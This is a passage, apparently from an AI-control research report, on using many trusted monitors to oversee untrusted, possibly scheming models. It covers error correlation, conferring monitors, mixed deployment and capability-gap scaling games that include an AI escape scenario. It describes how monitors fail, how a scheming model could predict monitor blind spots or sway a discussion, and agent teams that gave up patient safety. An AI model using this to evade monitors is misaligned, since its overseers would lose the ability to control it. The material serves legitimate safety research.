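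Before buying more weak monitors, a company should therefore check whether it can buy a better one. A monitor that is three times as sensitive is worth up to nine times the price of a weak one if errors are independent, and up to 81 times at c = 0.1. But the company can use the better monitor only if it trusts it. Once the company is running the most capable model it trusts, extra money mostly goes to adding more monitors.

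Some of the readings are also unnecessary, because most actions look harmless to the first monitor. Suppose one monitor with a sensitivity of 1.5 reads every action and passes the most suspicious quarter to 40 others. The average action then gets 11 readings instead of 41, a reduction of nearly three-quarters. However, the first monitor passes on only 79% of harmful actions, so the whole system can't catch more than that, a limit much like the one a blind spot creates.

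Computing power is growing quickly enough to make large groups of monitors easier to run. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. But a company can also use the new capacity to run more untrusted agents. If the numbers of agents and monitors both grow 4.6-fold, each action gets no more readings than before.

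A company can run more monitors per action only if monitors get cheaper relative to the model they watch, or if it spends a larger share of its budget on them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token (a word or part of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A company that kept the same weak monitors and spent the same amount on them could have gone from 20 readings of each action to 200.

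Long tasks may be an exception. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* suggests a shortage of capacity for long agentic work may be near, even as smaller models get cheaper. In the most demanding case it considers, a model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Monitoring a long task is similar, because the monitor reads a long record and writes a short verdict. Every extra monitor has to read that record again.

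Even if prices keep falling, the benefit of adding monitors depends on how correlated their errors are. Going from 20 monitors to 200 makes a group 3.2 times as sensitive if their errors are independent, but only 18% more sensitive if the correlation is 0.1 (c = 0.1). At that correlation, adding any number of monitors beyond 200 would increase sensitivity by at most another 2 or 3%.

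## Do different AI models miss the same things, and does conferring help?

Extra monitors add little if they make the same mistakes, so a company needs to know how much the mistakes of real models overlap. Researchers have measured this for hundreds of language models, but mostly on exam questions rather than records of harmful actions, so their figures are only a rough guide for monitors.

### How alike models' mistakes are

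Counting how often two models agree makes good models look more alike than they are, because they agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

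similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, which is halfway between 52% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for all the options instead of its top answer, so a tiny difference in confidence can't turn agreement into disagreement.

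Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more alike on hard questions than on easy ones, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models the average was 60%, against 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

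More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, but this is less worrying for trusted monitors than for the most capable models. If trusted models have to be too weak to scheme, they may also stay below the level at which models' mistakes are most alike, though each would still make more mistakes than a stronger model.

For monitors, it matters more whether two models misjudge the same actions, which the error correlation measures directly, than whether they choose the same wrong answer. A monitor has only two verdicts, so two monitors that misjudge the same action always agree.

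Several groups have estimated that correlation. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but their errors still had an average correlation of 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 models on two sets of exam questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claims, and found 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

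The highest figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison isn't exact.

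If monitors' scores were as correlated as these errors, the formula for the effective number would set these limits:

| Source | Error correlation | Most independent monitors any group could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| Chen | 0.38 to 0.46 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
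| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Even at the lowest correlation in the table, any number of weak monitors combined would do worse than a single monitor that is more than twice as sensitive as each of them.

### What mixing model families achieves

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families and found that using monitors from different companies helps less than the drop in correlation suggests. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

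The reason is that joint misses depend on how often each monitor misses as well as on the correlation. If two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful actions, and c is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + c√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two monitors from the same family each miss 25% of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Both monitors then miss the same 13.0% of harmful actions. Replacing one with an equally good monitor from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 11.1%. If the replacement misses 30%, the figure is 12.7%, and most of the benefit is lost. Keeping the original family but improving both monitors so that each misses only 20% lowers the share missed by both to 9.8%.

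Diversity matters more in a larger group. Ten monitors are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.36, and to 3.0 at 0.26. A company with two monitors should therefore choose them mainly for accuracy, while one with dozens has more reason to look for variety.

Average correlations are also a poor guide to how often models all fail together. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks, where all the models failed together 7.9% of the time. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

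Multiple-choice exams can hide these shared failures, because with enough models one of them will guess correctly. When Chen asked the models graduate-level science questions without answer options, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of questions. Similarly, a monitor that flags a harmful action for the wrong reason counts as a success in a test, but it might not flag the next action of the same kind.

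Unanimity doesn't prove much either. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable readings.

When errors overlap this much, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often looked like a consensus. Kohli's best judge also beat the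 full panel on two tasks, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and came within 0.2 points of it on the third.

A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models two claims that couldn't both be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 11% were. The test misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A monitor trained to avoid contradicting itself would make mostly errors of that kind.

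### Judges that favour models like themselves

A monitor can share mistakes with the model it watches as well as with other monitors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

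Judges' marks correlated with their similarity to the models they were judging, with an average correlation of 0.84 across all pairs. That overstates the favouritism, because better models should get higher marks from a good judge and also tend to resemble it. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Judges therefore seem to favour models similar to themselves, though less than the 0.84 average implies, and the bias isn't limited to models from the judge's own family.

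Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models, because judge and model shared many errors, and underrated stronger ones, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. A weak monitor that checks a stronger model's work this way would raise many false alarms.

Neither result shows that a monitor would excuse sabotage by a similar model. Sabotage is deliberate, so it may not involve a mistake that both models share. But an untrusted model might be able to predict what a similar monitor is likely to overlook. This should be harder if the monitor comes from a different model family.

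### Trusting many monitors at once

The monitors discussed so far are honest but fallible, but a company could also be wrong to trust its monitors. If it has misjudged one copy of a model, it has probably misjudged them all. In an interview quoted in the online essay *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, Shlegeris said a company like Google can assume that fewer than 1% of its employees are spies, but copies of one AI model are probably either all scheming or all honest.

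The essay discusses whether a company should run only the model it trusts most or a mixture of models. Running only the most trusted model gives the best chance that no model in the system is scheming, while a mixture gives a better chance that at least one isn't. The right choice depends on whether a few honest models are enough to prevent a disaster or a few scheming ones are enough to cause it.

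In the essay's example, a company has one model that it suspects least and nine that it suspects more. There is a 20% chance that all ten are scheming and a 20% chance that none are. In the remaining 60% of cases, each model's loyalty is independent, and the chance that it is scheming is 10% for the least suspect model and 20% for each of the others. The essay assumes that the risk of disaster rises with the fifth power of the share of models that are scheming, so that half the models scheming is only about 3% as dangerous as all of them. The best mixture then uses the least suspect model for 19% of the work and divides the rest equally. The same example gives very different results under other assumptions:

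| What determines the risk | Least suspect model only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth power of the scheming share | 26% | 20% |
| The scheming share itself | 26% | 31% |
| One scheming model is enough | 26% | 73% |

Almost all of the 20% in the first row comes from the case where every model is scheming. Mixing models can't reduce that part of the risk, which might arise from training methods that all the developers share.

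Monitors are usually closer to the first row, because a model that can only read and flag has few ways to cause harm by itself. If any flag triggers an investigation, one honest monitor may be enough, but in a majority vote the others would outvote it. The bottom row better describes models that can act on the outside world, since one of them alone might do irreversible damage. The essay therefore suggests giving the main work to the most trusted model and using a variety of others to check it. A company using trusted monitoring can't follow the first half of this advice, because it doesn't trust the model doing the work, but it can still use a variety of monitors.

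The essay also proposes that AI companies monitor one another's models. A commenter liked the idea but pointed out that models from different companies differ in ability. A rival's model might be a stronger monitor than the company's own trusted model, but the company would have less reason to trust it.

In a separate comment, a reader questioned how much a mixture helps when models do the work as well as the checking. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of picking a scheming model, and a scheming model watched by its own copies does serious harm 30% of the time. The overall risk is 15%. Splitting the work evenly between an honest model and a scheming one is worthwhile only if the risk falls below 15%. The scheming model gets half as many chances, which the commenter thought would make little difference, and an honest model may be watching it, which should matter more. The commenter wasn't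 sure this would halve the 30% risk and called for experiments.

Another comment suggested that scheming models from different companies might want similar things and cooperate. A footnote in the essay suggests that this would be harder for them than for copies of one model, because their goals might conflict and they would have more trouble coordinating. For simplicity, the essay still treats schemers from different models as no less dangerous than schemers that are copies of one model. The extra protection from using different models is plausible, but capable models make similar mistakes, which is a reason not to rely on it.

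### What happens when monitors confer

Voting and averaging combine verdicts that models reach separately. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether models do better if they discuss a case first. They used three small, cheap models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI.

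One of their four studies comes very close to trusted monitoring. The models read 50 records of a more capable agent doing office tasks. In 25 of the records the agent was also pursuing a hidden malicious goal, and the reasoning it displayed was innocent but made up. The experiment had three stages:

1. Each model rated each record six times, independently, from 0 for no concern to 10 for certain harm. That gave 18 ratings per record.
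2. The researchers formed six groups of three for each record, with one model from each family. Each member knew its own rating and reasons but not the others', and the group exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds until it agreed on a score.
3. Each model then gave a new rating in private, after seeing the whole discussion.

The researchers measured error on the sabotage records as the squared gap between the rating and the truth. On average, a group's agreed score had a smaller error than the mean of its members' first ratings, by 0.30 standard deviations of the difference between the two errors. If those differences followed a bell curve, discussion would beat simple averaging in about 62% of groups. The benefit was more consistent when all six groups were pooled for each record, with the pooled score improving on 19 of the 25 records.

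The paper also reports a much larger effect, 4.30 standard deviations, for six agreed scores compared with 18 separate ratings. That figure comes from repeatedly sampling the same ratings at random, so it mostly shows that the averages were stable. The 19 records out of 25 are a better guide to what a company could expect on new cases. None of these figures measures how many more harmful actions the group would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, so they can't be converted into a number of extra monitors.

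Discussion doesn't seem to have made the groups more suspicious of everything, which alone could have improved their results on sabotage. The highest average suspicion for any harmless record was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after it, so discussion produced no false alarms at the group level. But a practical monitor needs a false-alarm rate far below 1%, and 25 harmless records are too few to establish a rate that low. Even if the true rate were 11%, a test of this size would show no false alarms about one time in 20.

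Discussion seems to do more than show the members one another's scores. In another of the studies, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar. Seeing one another's estimates improved their accuracy, and talking improved it further. The paper also reports that discussion helped when the models judged scientific papers and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

Groups made up of three copies of one model gained nothing measurable from talking. The researchers tested this on the jars and on 20 of the scientific papers, with copies of each of the three models in turn:

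| Task | Benefit of discussion, mixed families | Benefit of discussion, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Scientific papers | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

The benefits are again in standard deviations, and none was statistically clear for copies. The researchers didn't test copies on sabotage. Copies would probably gain little there too, since they would have few different observations to exchange, but that is an inference from two quite different tasks.

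A mixed group still didn't always beat its best member. Gemini alone did better than the mixed groups on the jars and the football, and Claude alone did better on the scientific papers. On sabotage, Claude was slightly ahead of the groups overall, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and it was ahead in only 12 of the 25 records. A company that had chosen its sabotage monitor by performance on the jars would have picked Gemini, the least accurate of the three on sabotage. A group is therefore useful when nobody knows in advance which member to trust.

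Conferring also takes more computing than independent monitoring, because a discussion can involve 30 messages and a model has to process the full record to write each one. The experiment didn't give the independent monitors a comparable computing budget, so it doesn't show that discussion is the best use of the extra computing. It also used only one generation of small models, and the agent they watched was already a generation old. The records were fairly short, at 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and discussing the much longer records of current agents could be very expensive.

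After a discussion, the members no longer provide separate opinions. In the sabotage study, 93% of the private ratings in the third stage repeated the group's score. A scheming member could use the discussion to talk the others out of a correct suspicion. A company can limit that risk by collecting independent ratings before the discussion and investigating any extremely high one, whatever the group later decides.

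### Teams in which nobody checks

Other experiments make groups of models look much less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

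The teams gave up more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases nearly 60 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of cases caught, compared with the ordinary team:

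| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 60 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 11 |

Group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview but didn't help Opus 4.6. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better for most of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements.

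The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers kept to their own part of the work, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data. In 27% of runs on average, at least one member of an ordinary team noticed that the program was harming patients. If the nine agents had acted independently, that rate would mean each had just a 3.4% chance of noticing. When an agent did notice, it was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone.

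Statistically, differences in testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. This doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control them directly. Another model labelled the behaviours after it was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

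The evidence is weaker on a second task, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 percentage points, but the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points on average, while a lead with a safety document added 8.5. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams of Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent. Appointing a lead therefore looks useful, but the sepsis results probably overstate how much it helps on its own.

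### Why discussion helped one group and not the other

The two experiments gave their groups different jobs. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had every monitor judge the whole record, so no member could assume that someone else was checking. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams divided the work, and no programmer had to judge the whole system unless the researchers assigned that job. Conferring can correct a judgement that each member has already made, but it can't do much about a problem nobody has looked at.

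The groups also differed in their members. The programmers were all copies of one model, and copies gained nothing from discussion in the jar and paper studies either. But a lack of variety can't fully explain the teams' failures, because a safety lead that was another copy of the same model often repaired those failures. The single agents that did better were also the same model, so it could already spot the problem.

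The purpose of the conversation may also matter. The monitors had to agree on how suspicious a record was. The programmers used their chat mainly to fit the parts of a program together, under pressure to keep costs down, and safety was only one possible topic. The two experiments can't separate these explanations, since neither tested a mixed-family team with divided work, or copies discussing sabotage.

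A company with many monitors should have at least one read the whole record and give it the authority to stop the work. Splitting a long record among ten monitors costs about as much as having one read all of it, but a harmful plan may look innocent in every part, and each monitor may reasonably leave the other parts to the others. If several monitors read the whole record, the evidence favours choosing them from different model families and having each commit to a verdict before they confer.

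## How quickly does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

Each monitor's chance of catching a harmful action depends on how much more capable the untrusted model is. Engels and colleagues measured how that chance changes with the capability gap by having language models of different ability play games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight.

### Two ratings for every model

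The researchers call the overseeing side the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and every game ends in a win for one of them. They had each of 14 language models play as Guard against each one as Houdini, and recorded how often the Guard won. The results form a grid of win rates, with a row for each Guard and a column for each Houdini.

They fitted two Elo ratings per model to each game's grid of win rates, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. A model rated 1,100 as a Guard and 900 as a Houdini should win 76% of the time when it guards against a copy of itself.

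The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

### From general ability to skill at a task

Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game to follow a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows:

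skill = lowest level, if g is below g₁

skill = lowest level + slope × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

skill = highest level, if g is above g₂

With a slope of 2, a 100-point gain in general ability raises skill at the task by 200 points, while a slope of 0 means the gain has no effect on that skill.

To check the curve, the researchers used a game simple enough to have a perfect strategy. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The researchers asked various models to write a program that plays the game, then ran the programs against one another. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off among those that had found the perfect strategy. A few of the weaker models didn't fit this pattern well. The researchers suggest this is because Arena scores partly reflect which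 answers people like.

The counting game is still unfair after results level off. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16, because the opponent can say at most four numbers per turn. Once both players know this strategy, whoever goes first wins. A task that gave overseers that kind of advantage would stay safe however capable the untrusted model became. If the untrusted model had the advantage instead, even very good monitors wouldn't make the task safe.

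Skill at real oversight may have no ceiling, or one far above what current models can do. The researchers assumed that skill would keep rising when they projected their oversight game results to larger capability gaps.

### Which side gains more from general ability

Engels and colleagues then tested four games meant to resemble real oversight:

| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Overseers |
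|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | Five |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | One judge |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat, from a higher start | Rises faster | One model, judging five times |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | One |

In this version of the party game Mafia, one of six players is secretly the Mafia. Each night the Mafia removes a villager, and each day the survivors discuss who the Mafia might be and vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins once only one villager is left. Both sides' skill rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster, so in this game extra ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving. The researchers tested only this arrangement and warn that more Mafia players, or players of mixed ability, could change how fast each side's skill rises.

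In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the Guard, decides who is right. More able Guards did better, but more able debaters were no better at misleading them. That isn't surprising, because a stronger pair of debaters argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. The pattern held on three of four sets of questions, and on the fourth, neither side's rating changed much. Each set had only 20 questions. The researchers also point out that the game assumes the debaters oppose each other, whereas two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the Guard.

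Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to a monitor's ordinary work, and its results are the most worrying. The Houdini has to hide a flaw in a working program, and the Guard has to say whether there is one. Guards started with a large advantage. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdinis' skill rose steeply with general ability while the Guards' skill hardly rose, so the Guards' advantage shrank as the models improved.

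The steep rise reflects how often Houdinis produced working flaws, rather than how well they hid them. A Houdini also loses if its flaw doesn't work, and the weaker models often failed to produce one that did. Among the flaws that worked, those written by more able models were no harder to detect. Suppose Guards catch half of all working flaws, and a Houdini goes from producing a working flaw 25% of the time to producing one every time. Its win rate rises from 12.5% to 50%, a gain of 338 Elo points, even though it hides flaws no better than before. Once a model always produces a working flaw, any further rise would have to come from better concealment, and these models were too weak to show whether that happens.

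The researchers add that the flaws they used were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. Another weakness is that the win rates count only programs that a Houdini had altered. False alarms don't lower a Guard's rating, so it could raise that rating just by becoming more suspicious.

In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the company's monitor. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates five imaginary months of events and then decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games. More capable monitors did better, but being more capable mostly didn't help the model trying to escape. Rule changes meant to make capability matter for the escaping side made little difference.

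This result deserves the least weight of the four. The same model narrated every game, and it may not have been able to tell an excellent plan from a good one, in which case a better plan would have brought no advantage. The narrator also kept inventing a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the game is very different from a real escape.

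Another limitation of all four games is that the researchers instructed the models to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive during training might do it better.

### What a wider gap costs

In three of the four games, the Guard's skill rose at least as fast as the Houdini's, so oversight would get easier if trusted and untrusted models improved together. But trusted models may have to stay too weak to scheme while untrusted ones keep improving. Oversight would then depend on the Houdini's slope and how much the task favors the overseer, and the Guard's slope would no longer matter.

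On the rising part of the curve,

gap at the task = (Houdini's slope × gap in general ability) − overseer's head start

where the head start is the monitor's lead over a Houdini with the same general ability as the monitor. Suppose the head start is 200 points. One monitor's chance of winning is then:

| Houdini's slope | General gap of 200 | General gap of 400 | General gap of 800 | Monitors needed for an even chance at 800 |
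|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 50% | 24% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 24% | 3% | 23 |
| 2 | 24% | 3% | 0.03% | about 2,200 |

The last column assumes that one flag is enough and that the monitors err independently, and it ignores false alarms. The slopes are illustrative, but they show how much the number of monitors needed depends on the kind of task the untrusted model is doing. A wider gap doesn't raise that number when the slope is 0, as in Debate and roughly in Wargames, but when the slope is 2, doubling the general gap from 400 to 800 points raises it from 23 to about 2,200.

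Once the gap is large, the number of independent monitors needed grows exponentially with it, multiplying by ten for every further 400 points at the task. A company with ten times as many monitors could therefore contain a model with 400 more points of general ability if the slope is 1, but only 200 more if it is 2.

Correlated errors make this much worse. The correlations measured between real models suggest that a group of any size is worth at most about four independent models. A single monitor has an even chance of catching an action when the task gap is zero, and four independent monitors have an even chance at a gap of about 290 points. The comparison is rough because the limit of four comes from averaging scores, not from counting single flags. Still, it suggests that adding monitors can make up for a task gap of a few hundred points, but not a thousand.

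Changing the task to give the monitors a bigger head start avoids this limit, because it helps whether or not their errors are independent. Engels and colleagues similarly conclude that an oversight task should favour the overseer from the start, and that extra ability should help the overseer a lot and its opponent little.

### Five villagers against one Mafia

Mafia is the only one of the four games that sets several overseers against one opponent. Backdoor Code uses a majority of five verdicts, but all five come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes. The study didn't vary the number of villagers or verdicts, so the villagers' rating includes any advantage from being five, which can't be separated from their skill. The study therefore measures the effect of the capability gap far better than the effect of the number of overseers.

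The rules of Mafia do allow a calculation of what numbers would achieve without any skill. Suppose the group votes out a random player each day, starting before the first night. The chances are then:

| Villagers | Villagers win | Mafia wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 63% |
| 11 | 55% | 45% |
| 23 | 68% | 32% |

Each row has twice as many players as the one above, counting the Mafia, and each doubling divides the Mafia's chance of winning by about 1.4, so halving it takes four times as many players. Independent monitors do much better when any one of them can raise the alarm, because doubling their number squares the chance that they all miss. Villagers do worse because they have to agree on a suspect, and they lose a member whenever they choose wrongly and another every night.

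The same calculation casts doubt on how far the fitted lines can be extended. Engels and colleagues estimate that at a general gap of 400 points, overseers succeed 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate, even when a chain of overseers bridges the gap in the best number of steps. But Mafia villagers who ignored the discussion and voted at random would win 38% of the time, or 47% if the first night came before the first vote. (According to the paper, random players almost never win in any game except Debate, which doesn't seem right for Mafia.) Either a much stronger Mafia player can persuade villagers to choose worse than chance, or the fitted line becomes inaccurate well before 400 points.

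### How far apart 400 points is

The models in the study spanned 274 Arena points, from the weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, at 1,103 to the strongest, ChatGPT-4o, at 1,377. No pair was 400 points apart, and any conclusion about gaps larger than 274 points is extrapolation. Only eight of the 196 possible pairings of a Guard with a Houdini put the Guard more than 200 points behind.

Scores on today's leaderboard are spread more widely. On 22 November, Arena (2026), as the site is now called, listed 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that costs very little to run, had 1,305. By the Elo formula, that 222-point gap means people should prefer the small model's answer about 22% of the time.

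A gap of 400 Arena points is roughly the distance between the best public chatbot of late 2026 and a small one from three years earlier. A model 400 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, would score 1,127. Llama 3.2 3B once scored 1,103, but Arena's scale has since shifted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1,255 in early 2025 and now ranks just above OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 1,317 on an earlier 2026 Arena list. If the scores of other older models have risen by a similar amount, Llama 3.2 3B is now about 350 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, is among the 47 models ranked below Llama 3.2 3B.

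Few companies would choose such an old model as a monitor, so the gaps that matter in practice look small on Arena. Arena scores barely reflect how recent models differ on difficult work, because they measure which answers people prefer in conversation, and most conversations don't need much ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scores 1,502, while its much older Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1,503.

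Gaps on a particular task can be much larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) measures the gap by how many problems each model solves alone. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of a set of logic problems and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. If each problem counts as an opponent, that is a gap of about 230 Elo points, slightly more than the Arena gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B.

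A company that wants to know how far its monitors lag behind the untrusted model should therefore test both on the work in question. But how well a model solves problems is only a proxy for how well it can hide a harmful action or notice one.

### Varying the judges

Several studies from 2026 vary either the number of judges or their ability, but none tests the judges against an opponent trying to get past them.

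Kohli calculated the effective number of judges for every possible subset of the nine-model panel. On average, five judges were worth 1.96 independent ones, and adding the other four raised that by only about 0.2. The best of the more sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when it could use the correct answers to set the weights. But the judges were close in ability, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so the study can't show how many weak judges equal a strong one.

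*CoEval* (2026) measures the reliability of a panel of judges by how consistently they score the same answers, with 1 being perfect. Two well-chosen judges reached 0.70, but adding judges that agreed less with the rest lowered reliability to 0.45 and then to 0.40. By the standard formula for such panels, adding two judges as consistent as the first pair would have raised it to 0.82.

*CoEval* also offers a remedy, which is to weight each judge by how well it agrees with the others. Adding six judges that answered at random to a panel of four left the weighted panel's accuracy at 0.25, but lowered the accuracy of a plain average to 0.16. The weighting works because random judges don't agree with anyone. It would be risky for monitors, because a monitor that detects something all the others miss also disagrees with them, and the weighting would give it little weight as if it were faulty.

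A panel of judges can also be consistent but inaccurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared a panel of 32 models with the range of opinions that people gave on the same items. It measures separately how varied the judges' errors are and how closely the panel reproduces the human answers, and finds that a panel can do well on one measure and badly on the other, depending on the task.

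*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) varied the judges' ability but not their number. Judges at three levels of ability evaluated the same pair of stronger models, which either debated or worked through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative format than with debate, whereas the two stronger levels did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The best way to organise oversight may therefore change as the gap widens, and a method that works well in tests with a fairly able monitor could be the wrong one for a weaker monitor. The cooperative format is also risky if the stronger models are untrusted, because they could agree on a falsehood.

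*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that when a lie detector of fixed accuracy checked models' answers during training, larger models ended up with a smaller share of answers that were deceptive and went undetected. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, that share was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. (The shares can exceed 1% presumably because training pushes a model towards the lies that its detector misses.) Qwen models showed the same trend, with more noise. These results don't establish that oversight gets easier as models grow, because the researchers set the detector's accuracy in advance and so didn't test whether larger models' lies are harder to detect.

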